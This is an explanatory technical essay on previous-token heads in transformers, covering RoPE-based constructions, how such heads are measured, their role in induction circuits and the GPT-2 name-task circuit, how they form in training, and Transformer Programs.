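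### A sum of cosines in RoPE models

In a model with RoPE, a first-layer head has no position variable to read in the residual stream, and position enters only through the rotation of its queries and keys. Suppose that a head computes the same query vector at every position, and also the same key vector at every position. Its score then depends only on the offset $d = i - j$, the number of steps back:

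$$s(d) = \sum_m A_m \cos(\theta_m d + \varphi_m)$$

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, write the score in this form. $A_m$ depends on the lengths of coordinate pair $m$ in the query and the key, $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the two pairs before the rotation, and $\theta_m$ is again the speed at which the pair turns.

To build a previous-token head, Barbero and colleagues set each key to the query turned by one step. This makes $\varphi_m = -\theta_m$, so every cosine peaks at offset 1:

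$$s(d) = \sum_m A_m \cos\big((d-1)\,\theta_m\big)$$

This is the formula for several circles again, but here the constant query and key carry no information about position or tokens.

The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per position. If a head used only this pair, with $A = 20$, the positions at offsets 0 and 2 would score 9.2 below the peak at offset 1. The position at offset 7 would score only 0.8 below it, since six radians are almost a full turn. The position at offset 45 would score only 0.003 below it, since 44 radians are very close to seven full turns (43.98 radians) and $\cos 44 \approx 0.9998$. Even with $A = 1000$, this last gap would be just 0.16.

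Additional frequencies break this tie. In a head with queries of length 64, the next pair turns by 0.75 radians per position in the standard setting. At offset 45 it is about a quarter turn past a peak, so with $A = 20$ it contributes almost nothing, compared with 20 at offset 1.

However, adding frequencies cannot prevent near-ties in arbitrarily long texts. *WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with constant queries and keys, infinitely many offsets score within any chosen margin of the maximum, whatever the frequencies. Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can put as close to 100% of its attention as desired on the previous position. The two results are compatible because Barbero and colleagues first fix the maximum text length, then choose query and key vectors with large enough norms for that length. If the model's weights stay fixed and the text keeps growing,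 near-ties eventually appear.

Du and colleagues show such rivals in head L0H20 of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. They averaged the head's attention pattern over 100 book excerpts of 4,096 tokens each. The weight concentrates on offset 1, but a considerable part goes to many larger offsets, forming what they call "ghost" sub-diagonals. When they let each pair contribute to the score only within its first full turn, these sub-diagonals disappeared.

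Making the same change to all heads raised the model's score on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, from 35.7 to 40.0, and it helped four of the five models tested. The gain suggests the repeated turns do more harm than good overall, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from previous-token heads.

### Measuring attention to the previous position

The usual way to identify a previous-token head is to average its weight at offset 1 over all positions in a text of $n$ tokens, and then over many texts:

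$$\text{score}_1 = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1}$$

A looser method counts a head as a previous-token head if its average attention weight is highest at offset 1. In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads meet this criterion, so the label gives little information about what a head does.

Cheng and colleagues measured average attention at every offset from 0 to 4 in three models with RoPE. They used 500 long documents from a benchmark, cut to 6,000 tokens each, and left out the first four positions, which tend to attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. They counted a head if its average at some offset reached 0.1. A head that attended evenly would average about 0.0015 at this length. For offset 1, they list 39 of the 448 heads in Gemma 7B.

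They then repeated the measurement on 500 sequences of random tokens, drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. In ordinary text, neighbouring tokens are related, so a head that attends to related tokens will often attend to the previous one. In random text, a token's identity gives no information about its position, so if the weight still concentrates at offset 1, the head must be using position.

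The table gives the three highest-scoring heads at offset 1 in each model. The last two columns come from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues switched off the rotation for a few of the fastest or slowest frequencies.

| Model | Head | Text | Random tokens | Text, some fast frequencies off | Text, some slow frequencies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 |
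| Gemma 7B | L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 7B | L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3 8B | L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3 8B | L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3 8B | L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.035 | 0.341 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.108 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.647 |

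Eight of the nine heads score higher on random tokens than on text, so their preference for the previous position does not come from the meaning of the tokens. The difference is large for Gemma's L13H3, which puts three quarters of its attention on the previous position in random text but only a third in ordinary text. The previous position may be a fallback for this head when no other token draws more attention. Testing it only on random tokens would overestimate how well the rule describes it in normal use.

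Neither column would show the problem with doubled tokens in GPT-2's early heads, because doubled tokens are uncommon in ordinary text and almost never occur in random text. With Qwen's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a random sequence of 6,000 tokens has roughly a 4% chance of containing a doubled token. To tell whether a head attends to the previous position or to the most recent different token, one has to add repetitions on purpose.

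The averages also leave out the value variable, as does any measure of attention weights. To check that variable, one has to examine the OV circuit or intervene on the head's output.

### Where the constant query comes from

The RoPE construction needs a query and a key that are the same for every token, and Cheng and colleagues found that trained heads come close to this. For each head, they calculated the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. In the nine heads of the table, this share was at least 88% for the queries and between 70% and almost 100% for the keys. The residual-stream vectors that these heads read vary much more, with only 17% to 39% along one direction.

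In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the constant part comes from the token embeddings. These all point partly in a common direction, and the query and key matrices of these heads pick out mainly this shared component. In Qwen2.5, Cheng and colleagues attribute the constant part to large bias vectors that the model adds to every query and key. In such heads, the token–token part of the score is nearly the same for all pairs, so almost all the variation comes from the rotation.

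As the construction predicts, the fast frequencies matter most. In models with 64 frequencies, Cheng and colleagues switched off the rotation for six frequencies from the fastest third, and the average of Llama's L0H2 fell from 0.560 to 0.114. Switching off six from the slowest third left it at 0.557, because slow pairs barely turn between one position and the next and so cannot distinguish neighbouring positions. But the averages of the two later Gemma heads fell to the same value whichever frequencies lost their rotation, so the experiment does not show that fast frequencies matter more for those heads.

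Barbero and colleagues independently found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B by looking for heads with unusually long queries and keys in the fast pairs. They call it head 8, which may be L0H7 under a different numbering. If its queries and keys followed the construction exactly, the previous position would get the highest score that vectors of these lengths can reach, which is the product of their lengths divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. For seven tokens of a sample text, the actual score was between 18% and 45% of this limit.

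Two heads that attend to the current token, which only need the query and key to be equal, mostly scored 70% to 90% of the limit. Barbero and colleagues expected the previous-token head to do worse because it has to learn a separate rotation for each pair. They describe what Gemma learned as strikingly similar to their construction, but the figures for this head show only a partial match. That match is good enough in practice, since the previous position scored at least 10 points above the current one for each of the seven tokens, so the current token got almost no weight.

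Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-layer model, gradient descent produces a previous-token head in the first layer if all token embeddings share a common component and the cosines add up to a single sharp spike. The tests on random tokens support the claim that the pattern does not depend on the text once the model has learned it, which is narrower than their conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. Most heads in the same models lack the pattern, so it must still depend on the trained weights.

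### Exceptions and near misses

A small model with absolute position embeddings has an exception at the start of the text. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, a blog post, examines head L0H3 in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. The post reports runs of the model on random tokens with only the position embeddings, with only the token embeddings, and with both. In the main example, the current position is 8, counting from 0.

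With position embeddings alone, position 7 scores highest and gets nearly all the weight. Positions 6 and 8 come next with roughly equal scores, as they would on the circle. With token embeddings alone, all the weight goes to the start marker at position 0. With both, the weight falls mainly on positions 0 and 7, and positions 6 and 8 get about 7% each.

The position embeddings alone cannot make this head attend from position 1 to position 0. This usually has little effect on its attention, because the token embedding of the start marker at position 0 attracts attention anyway. A further test measured how well the model continues a repeated pair of tokens, which it does with an induction head that relies on the previous-token head. The model gave the correct continuation an average probability of 0.055 when the pair had first appeared at positions 1 and 2, but only 0.0000072 when it had first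 appeared at positions 0 and 1, with no start marker.

The exception in the attention pattern may not cause this failure. The author points out that the fault could also lie in what L0H3 copies from position 0, or in the queries and keys of the induction head. The failure probably arises because the model always saw a start marker at position 0 in training and never had to treat that position as ordinary text. The previous-token rule can therefore describe the head correctly on all text of the kind it was trained on, but still fail when the marker is missing.

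Other heads attend to the previous position only if it holds a certain token. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe one step back scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and everything else around zero or below, so the softmax gives the apostrophe over 100 times as much weight as the start marker. The head's key variables are position and token identity together, and its rule defaults to the start marker. Its average attention at offset 1 would be higher in text full of contractions than in text without any, although its rule stays the same.

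Heads that join pieces of words, like head 7 in the first layer of GPT-2 small, often attend to the previous position because the missing piece of a word is usually there. In random tokens the right piece is almost never nearby, so the head's attention depends mainly on its preference for recent tokens. If a head's average attention to the previous position is much lower on random tokens than on ordinary text, this suggests that the head relies on pairs of tokens that belong to the same word.

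It is less clear that "previous token" is a useful description of heads that spread their attention over several recent tokens. Gemma's L0H1 passes the threshold of Cheng and colleagues at offsets 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it appears on four of their lists. Its averages at offsets 2, 3 and 4 are 0.302, 0.197 and 0.101. Similarly, the look-back-two head in the small two-layer model puts 59% of its weight two steps back, 28% on the previous position and 10% three steps back, based on position alone. Once the token embeddings are included, it computes something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

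One can measure this spread by dividing one by the sum of the squared weights. An even spread over ten positions gives 10, and a head that attends to a single position gives 1. The circle with $\theta = 36°$ and $\beta = 20$ gives about 1.1, so it is reasonable to describe it by one matching position. The look-back-two head gives about 2.3 even without the token embeddings. The rule "copy the token two steps back" would leave out more than 40% of what this head copies. Its positional kernel, a short list of weights by offset, is almost as brief and much more accurate.

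## What later heads do with the previous token

Once a previous-token head has run, each position also holds the identity of the token before it. How this variable affects the model's predictions depends on which later components read it.

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when a later head reads what an earlier head wrote. There are three kinds, one for each vector that a head computes:

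- **Key-composition:** The later head uses "previous token" as its key variable, so it can look for positions by what came before them.
- **Query-composition:** The later head uses "previous token" as its query variable, so the token before the current one helps to determine where it looks.
- **Value-composition:** The later head copies "previous token" from the position it attends to. If it is a previous-token head itself, it copies the token two steps back.

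Key- and query-composition change where the later head attends. Value-composition leaves the later head's attention pattern unchanged and makes the two heads act like one combined head, whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one step back but none that attend two steps back, and they suggest that combined heads may attend two steps back instead. In the two-layer model they analyzed, however, combined heads contributed little. Feed-forward layers can also use the previous token, for example to respond to a pair of neighbouring tokens.

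### The induction rule

An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head raises the probability of "B". Its query variable is the current token, its key variable is the previous token, and the two match if they are equal. Its value variable is the token at the matching position.

Take the text "a b c a b" with a start marker in front of it, at position 1:

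| Position | Token | Previous token, from the first head | Matching position | Token copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | start marker | none | none |
| 3 | b | a | none | none |
| 4 | c | b | none | none |
| 5 | a | c | 3 | b |
| 6 | b | a | 4 | c |

At position 5, the current token is "a". Only position 3 has "a" as its previous token, so the head attends there and copies "b", which is the next token. A one-layer model cannot follow this rule because its key at position 3 is computed only from "b" and the position, not from the "a" before it.

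When no earlier token matches the current one, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the start marker and add almost nothing. When several positions match, the rule does not determine which one the head attends to. The rule can also make the model's predictions worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, the model gave "Potter" a lower probability than before.

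### The score as a product of two heads

Let the first head have attention weights $a^{(1)}_{jl}$ and the OV circuit $W_{OV}^{(1)}$. Leaving out position, the second head reads

$$x_j = e_j + \sum_{l \le j} a^{(1)}_{jl}\, e_l\, W_{OV}^{(1)}$$

Both the query side and the key side of the second head's score contain such a sum, so the score has four parts. The induction rule needs the part that compares the current token with the token that the first head moved:

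$$s^{\text{ind}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{l \le j} a^{(1)}_{jl}\; e_i \,\big[\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}\big]\, e_l^{\top}$$

If the first head attends only to the previous position, the sum has a single term, with $l = j-1$. The product in brackets then acts as the matching rule between the token at $i$ and the token before $j$. For induction, this rule must give each token a high score with itself and a low score with other tokens.

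The first head does not have to put all its weight on the previous position. Suppose it puts 90% there and 5% each on the current position and the one two steps back, and that the matching part gives a score of 10 to identical tokens and 0 to others. If the current token is "a", the position after an earlier "a" scores 9, while the earlier "a" itself and the position two steps after it each score 0.5. After the softmax, the right position gets about 4,900 times as much weight as either of them.

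To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of the matrix product with the sizes of its factors. For key-composition, in the notation used here, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,(W_{OV}^{(1)})^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, the induction heads had strong key-composition with a first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token. Their original diagram showed no other composition, but a software error had hidden some of it. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

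A large product shows only that the second head reads what the first one wrote, not that it looks for equal tokens. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore also checks the eigenvalues of the matching part, which should be mostly positive if tokens score highly with themselves. They were mostly positive for the induction heads, and so were those of the OV circuits, as copying requires. The paper treats positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying or matching, but not proof.

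An induction head can also match more than one token. For a two-token match, the query needs the token one step back and the key needs the token two steps back. Elhage and colleagues found heads in other two-layer models that attend a little further than the previous token, presumably for this purpose.

### Passing on a position instead

A model can produce the same attention pattern without a previous-token head. Instead, a duplicate-token head attends from the current token to an earlier copy of it and records that copy's position. A later head shifts this position forward by one and attends there.

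| Earlier head | Later head's query variable | Later head's key variable | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token head | token | previous token | equal |
| duplicate-token head | position of the earlier copy | position | key = query + 1 |

At position 5 of the example above, the duplicate-token head attends to the "a" at position 2 and writes "2". The later head turns this into 3, attends there and copies "b". This is query-composition, and here it requires the first head to copy position information from position 2 to position 5. Models with RoPE add no position information to the residual stream, so they can't use this method directly. *Induction heads*, a blog post that compares the two mechanisms, notes that such a model might compute positions itself and use those, but its author knew of no evidence that this happens.

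Olsson and colleagues report signs of the position-passing method in GPT-2, which has position embeddings in its residual stream. Both methods produce the same attention pattern, so researchers can only tell them apart by changing the later head's keys and queries separately.

### Mixing each key with the one before

If induction heads need earlier heads only to shift the keys by one step, building that step into the architecture should make those heads unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues tested this by giving every head one extra trainable number $\alpha$, which mixes each key with the previous one:

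$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, a position's key describes the previous token, while its value still describes the token at the position itself. A single head can then follow the induction rule. The change amounts to a convolution of width two over the keys. Elhage and colleagues point out that any convolution over positions equals a sum of heads that each attend at one fixed distance, and a previous-token head attends at a distance of one.

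They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary models with two or more layers acquired most of it abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. The difference in loss rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, which means the 500th token typically got about 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never made this jump, but one-layer models with mixed keys did, and deeper models with mixed keys made it earlier than ordinary models of the same depth.

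This is better evidence than the shared timing alone, because the only thing that changed was how easily a head could use the previous token in its keys. But it doesn't show that induction accounts for all in-context learning in large models, where other kinds of composition may form in the same period. Ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers, but Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models.

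### L2H2 and L4H11 in a task with names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small preferred it to the other name 99.3% of the time, with a logit that was 3.56 higher on average. The circuit they found has 26 heads and uses all three kinds of composition:

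1. L2H2 and L4H11, the two previous-token heads described earlier, copy "John" to the next position, which holds "went".
2. At the second "John", the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 match "John" with the previous token stored at "went", and attend there (key-composition).
3. At the end of the sentence, four other heads attend to the second "John" and copy a signal that the induction heads left there (value-composition).
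4. This signal enters the queries of the heads that produce the answer, so that they avoid "John", attend to "Mary" and copy that name (query-composition).

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads behind the second step. This method replaces a head's output only where certain later components read it. They ran the model on versions of each sentence with three unrelated names, then fed each earlier head's output from that run only into the induction heads' keys at "went". This clearly lowered the logit difference for L2H2 and L4H11. When they did the same with the induction heads' queries at the second "John", no head had a significant effect. In this task, the induction heads therefore use the previous token rather than a position passed on by a duplicate-token head. Other heads or other GPT-2 models could still use a passed-on position.

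L2H2 and L4H11 also had the highest average attention to the previous position on random tokens. To measure how much they matter, Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside the circuit with their average outputs, then did the same to selected heads within it:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| none | 3.10 |
| L2H2 | 2.28 |
| L4H11 | 1.75 |
| L2H2 and L4H11 | 1.31 |
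| three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |

The duplicate-token heads matter because they attend from the second "John" directly to the first, so they provide similar information without any previous-token head. One of them is L0H1, apparently the same head 1 whose token–token table has a clear diagonal. These figures describe the isolated circuit, and in the full model other heads could make up for some of the loss.

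The induction heads have an unusual role here, since copying "went" would not help when the answer is a name. When Wang and colleagues replaced the combined output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position, the logit difference dropped almost as much as when they altered the four heads in step 3. Output from sentences with different names in the same positions had little effect. So the later heads use the position of the first "John", probably as a distance from the second. How the induction heads encode this is unknown.

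### Where a head looks and what it is for

"Previous-token head" is arguably a poor name for L4H11, because it describes where the head looks, not what the model uses it for. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about their two-layer model, where someone who didn't know about the key-composition would completely misunderstand the previous-token head's role, even with a perfect record of its attention. Later heads can use the previous token to help continue a repeated phrase, recognise a pair of neighbouring tokens or locate a repeated name.

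The objection applies to the name but doesn't make the rule wrong. L4H11 writes the previous token at "went" whether or not the sentence later repeats "John". The effect of that variable depends on the weights of the components that read it, and those components need their own descriptions. Ablating a previous-token head on a single task doesn't measure its overall importance, because other components may read its output on other text. The same difficulty arises one step later, with the induction heads. On repeated random tokens, L5H5 and L6H9 raise the logit of the token they attend to, but in the task with names, the model uses their output as a pointer.

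### How the step arises in training

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied how induction heads form, using artificial text. Most characters followed each other with the frequencies found in Shakespeare. But in each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a character chosen for that sequence alone, so the model had to look up the pair in the context. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

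They then simplified the model so that each step of induction had its own matrix. The embeddings were random vectors that did not change in training. Such vectors are almost at right angles to each other in many dimensions, so a matrix can store a list of pairs. With $e(k)$ for the embedding of token $k$, the two QK circuits that solve the task are

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t^{\top}\, p_{t-1}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \sum_{k} e(k)^{\top}\,\big(e(k)\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)$$

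The first matrix pairs each position with the one before it, and the second pairs each token with the form in which the first head writes it. A third matrix turns the attended token into a prediction. With random position embeddings, no single rotation works for all positions, so the model has to learn each pair separately. It learned the pairs among the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because attending to a trigger's first occurrence is usually enough. For part of training, the previous-token rule therefore held only near the start of the text.

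Bietti and colleagues found that the model learns the output matrix first, then the second layer's matching matrix, and finally the previous-token matrix. The output matrix can be learned first because evenly spread attention is enough to learn it. Whenever a trigger recurs, the right answer is already somewhere in the context. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to learn all three matrices.

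The training data also determined the matching rule. An induction head trained with varying triggers responded to any repeated token, while one trained with fixed triggers responded only to those triggers, as if most of the diagonal of the same-token matrix were missing.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) examined a small two-layer language model without feed-forward layers, trained on real text. The model first learned pairs of tokens, then short phrases, some with gaps. It then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple short phrases. Their evidence includes an estimate of how much information a head's weights hold about a given kind of text. In these heads, the estimate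 for phrases that a one-layer model can predict later fell relative to the estimate for ordinary text.

The two orders need not conflict. In the artificial text, the previous token is useful only for induction, so the first head has little to learn until the second layer can use its output. In real text, the previous token also helps predict common phrases, so a previous-token head could be useful before any induction head exists. The difference in data may not be the whole explanation, because the model trained on artificial text was also much simpler, with frozen embeddings and one head per layer.

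Induction heads take longer to form when the context is longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal version of the task in a modified transformer. They prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and in their experiments only three of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

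### Copying whole words

Token-level induction is poorly suited to words of several tokens, and even less suited to translation, where the two words may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each also have concept-level heads, which copy whole words. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token-level induction heads attend to "window", while its concept-level heads attend to "ane", where the model has probably assembled the meaning of the whole word.

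To find the concept-level heads, they took each head's output at the position just before a repeated word and moved it into a text without a repeated word. They then measured the effect on the word's second token. A head that raises the second token's probability this early must carry information about more than the next token. Few heads scored highly on both this test and the corresponding one for single random tokens.

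Ablations separated the two kinds of head further. Without its main token-level heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens but could still translate lists of words. Removing its main concept-level heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since both kinds of head can copy them. With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list expression. The results were less clear for Pythia, which had the least training data of the four models. The separation was generally weaker when Feucht and colleagues used only single-token words, so the number of tokens per word explains part of it.

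A one-step previous-token head cannot supply the key that a concept-level head needs. At "ane", the last token of "windowpane", the previous-token head writes "p", but the concept-level head has to find "ane" from whatever came before "window". The key variable must be something like "what came before this word", and other heads or layers have to bring that information to the word's last token. Feucht and colleagues established where concept-level heads attend and what they copy, but not how the model computes this variable.

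## Transformers written out as whole programs

A whole program covers every input to a model, whereas the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small covers only one kind of sentence. The program gives a rule for each head, a function for each feed-forward layer, and the way their outputs combine into a prediction. Researchers can either restrict training so that every possible outcome is a program, or train an ordinary transformer and rewrite it as a program afterwards. Restricted training gives an exact program, but only for a model of an unusual design that is harder to train. Rewriting works on ordinary transformers, but so far only on small ones trained for a single task, and the short programs it produces do not match the model on every input.

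Both methods borrow from compilers such as Tracr, which turn RASP programs into weights. Each component of a compiled model writes to its own directions in the residual stream, so the variables never mix. Compiled models make good test cases because researchers know the right program in advance, and several projects have tried to recover it from the weights. A method that works on compiled models may still fail on trained ones, because ordinary training doesn't keep variables apart. Friedman and colleagues write that RASP and Tracr offer no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into a program.

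### Restricting what training can produce

Friedman and colleagues therefore changed the transformer itself, and they call the resulting models Transformer Programs. Every variable has its own block of $k$ coordinates, one for each possible value, and at each position exactly one of them is 1. The stream starts with two blocks, one for the token and one for the position. Each head appends its output as a new block instead of adding it to existing numbers, so a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer ends up with $(2 + LH)\,k$ coordinates.

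A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It makes each choice with a gate, a list of zeros with a single 1. With $m$ variables in the stream, the query matrix is

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi_c \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_c \pi_c = 1$$

where $I$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. If the stream holds token and position and the gate is $(0, 1)$, then $x_i W_Q$ is simply the position block. The key and the value have their own gates.

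The matching rule is a table $M$ of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row, so each query value matches a single key value. "Same token" and "previous position" fit this form, but "key less than query" does not. Friedman and colleagues also tried models whose tables had several ones per row. These performed about as well but were harder to understand.

Each head attends to exactly one position, because an average of two tokens would not be a token. To break ties, the model multiplies the 0/1 score by a number that falls from 1 at a distance of one step to $1/N$ at a distance of $N$, the length of the text. The closest match then scores highest. The current position also gets the factor $1/N$, so the head attends to it only when no other position matches. If nothing matches, the first position gets a score of 1.

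Gradient descent cannot directly adjust choices of this kind, since there is nothing between one gate setting and another. Trying every setting is also out of the question. With two variables of ten values each, a first-layer head has $2^3$ gate settings and $10^{10}$ possible tables. The model instead learns a number $\phi_c$ for each option $c$ and, during training, uses a random mixture of the options called a Gumbel-Softmax sample:

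$$w_c = \frac{e^{(\phi_c + g_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{(\phi_{c'} + g_{c'})/\tau}}$$

The $g_c$ are random noise, which makes the model try different options, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly it mixes them. Suppose two options have $\phi$ values of 1 and 0 and the noise is zero. At $\tau = 3$ they get weights of 0.58 and 0.42, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the first gets 0.99995. Friedman and colleagues lowered $\tau$ from 3 to 0.01 during training. After training, they kept only the most probable option for each choice and translated the resulting model into Python, with one function per matching rule. The Python program computes exactly the same outputs as that model.

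### Two heads that look up a number

The first test was a task with alternating letters and numbers. Given "b3c4a3c", the model should output 4, the number that followed the earlier "c". If the last letter is new, it should output "unknown". The model had two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers, and it was perfectly accurate on sequences outside its training set. The best of five training runs produced this program, shortened here:

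```python
# Head 1: query = position, key = position, value = token
def predicate_1(q_position, k_position):
    if q_position in {1, 9}: return k_position == 0
    if q_position == 2:      return k_position == 1
    ...                      # 3 to 8: also one step back

# Head 2: query = token, key = output of head 1, value = token
def predicate_2(token, previous_token):
    if token == "a": return previous_token == "a"
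    if token == "b": return previous_token == "b"
    ...                      # "c" and "d" likewise
    return previous_token == PADDING   # numbers and markers
```

The two heads implement the induction rule. With a start marker at position 0, "b3c4a3c" occupies positions 1 to 7. At position 4, which holds the number 4, head 1 writes the previous token, "c". At position 7, head 2 attends to position 4 because its previous token is "c", and copies the 4. For a new letter, no key matches, so head 2 defaults to the start marker, which the output layer can turn into "unknown".

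Friedman and colleagues describe head 1 as attending to the previous position everywhere, but in the code it attends from position 9 to position 0. This error is harmless because sequences have at most ten tokens, so no later position can use what the head writes at position 9. The exception is one line of the program, but it would hardly show in an average of the head's attention.

The rule is also a list of separate cases. Nothing in the weights connects "2 attends to 1" with "3 attends to 2", so a longer text would need more cases, each learned separately. The circle construction described earlier needs only one rotation for all positions.

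### What Transformer Programs could and could not learn

In 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained models on seven tasks from the original RASP paper. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. They added heads that count matches and feed-forward layers that act as lookup tables. The last column gives the length of the program after they removed unreachable code and merged cases.

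| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines of Python | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Count the tokens that share a count | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency ("Most-Freq") | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one kind | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

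Five of the seven models scored above 99%, but standard transformers did better on most tasks. The gap widened when Friedman and colleagues raised both the vocabulary and the maximum length from 8 to 16. In the hardest setting, the Transformer Program scored more than 50 percentage points below the standard transformer.

The main cause seems to be training, not the limits of the format. A short program can reverse strings of any length with two layers and one head per layer. The first head copies the position of the end marker, a feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and the second head attends to the position that results. Friedman and colleagues set parts of a model to this solution by hand, let it learn the rest, and repeated each run with three random starts:

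| Part left to training | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23, 24, 24 |
| Only the feed-forward weights and output layer | 100, 100, 81 |
| Also which variables head 1 reads | 36, 44, 42 |
| Also the matching rule of head 1 | 99, 84, 78 |
| Also which variables head 2 reads | 17, 14, 20 |
| Also the matching rule of head 2 | 38, 40, 19 |
| Also which variables the feed-forward layer reads | 95, 94, 95 |

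In both layers, it was hard to learn which variables a head should use, even when its matching rule was already correct. A rule for the wrong variables is useless, so getting one part right helps a model little until the others are right too. The first head's matching rule was much easier to learn than the second's, probably because it only has to find the end marker.

Position was the most common variable. Most first-layer heads that copied a value used position as both the query and the key and the token as the value, the same three variables as a previous-token head. In later layers, heads more often copied the output of an earlier head.

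### A head that copies a word class

Ordinary language has too many words to give each one its own coordinate. For named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, organisations and places, the model instead learned to describe each word by four class variables with 32 possible values each. The data were English Reuters news sentences of at most about 30 words, and the vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words.

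| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

F1 combines precision (the share of marked names that are right) and recall (the share of real names that the model marks). The Transformer Program scored higher than the standard transformer, but both were small models trained on this data alone, starting from existing word vectors. We can infer little from the comparison about how the method would fare against a large pretrained model. On four text-classification tasks, the two types of model scored within about three points of each other.

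One first-layer head uses position as its query and key variable and attends one step back. Its value variable is the fourth class variable, not the token. One of that variable's 32 values covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match", among other words. If the previous word belongs to this class, the program is more likely to label the current word as a location. Because the words in the class share a value, the head cannot pass on the difference between "at" and "Saturday". The label "previous-token head" would fit its attention pattern but would wrongly suggest that it copies which word came before.

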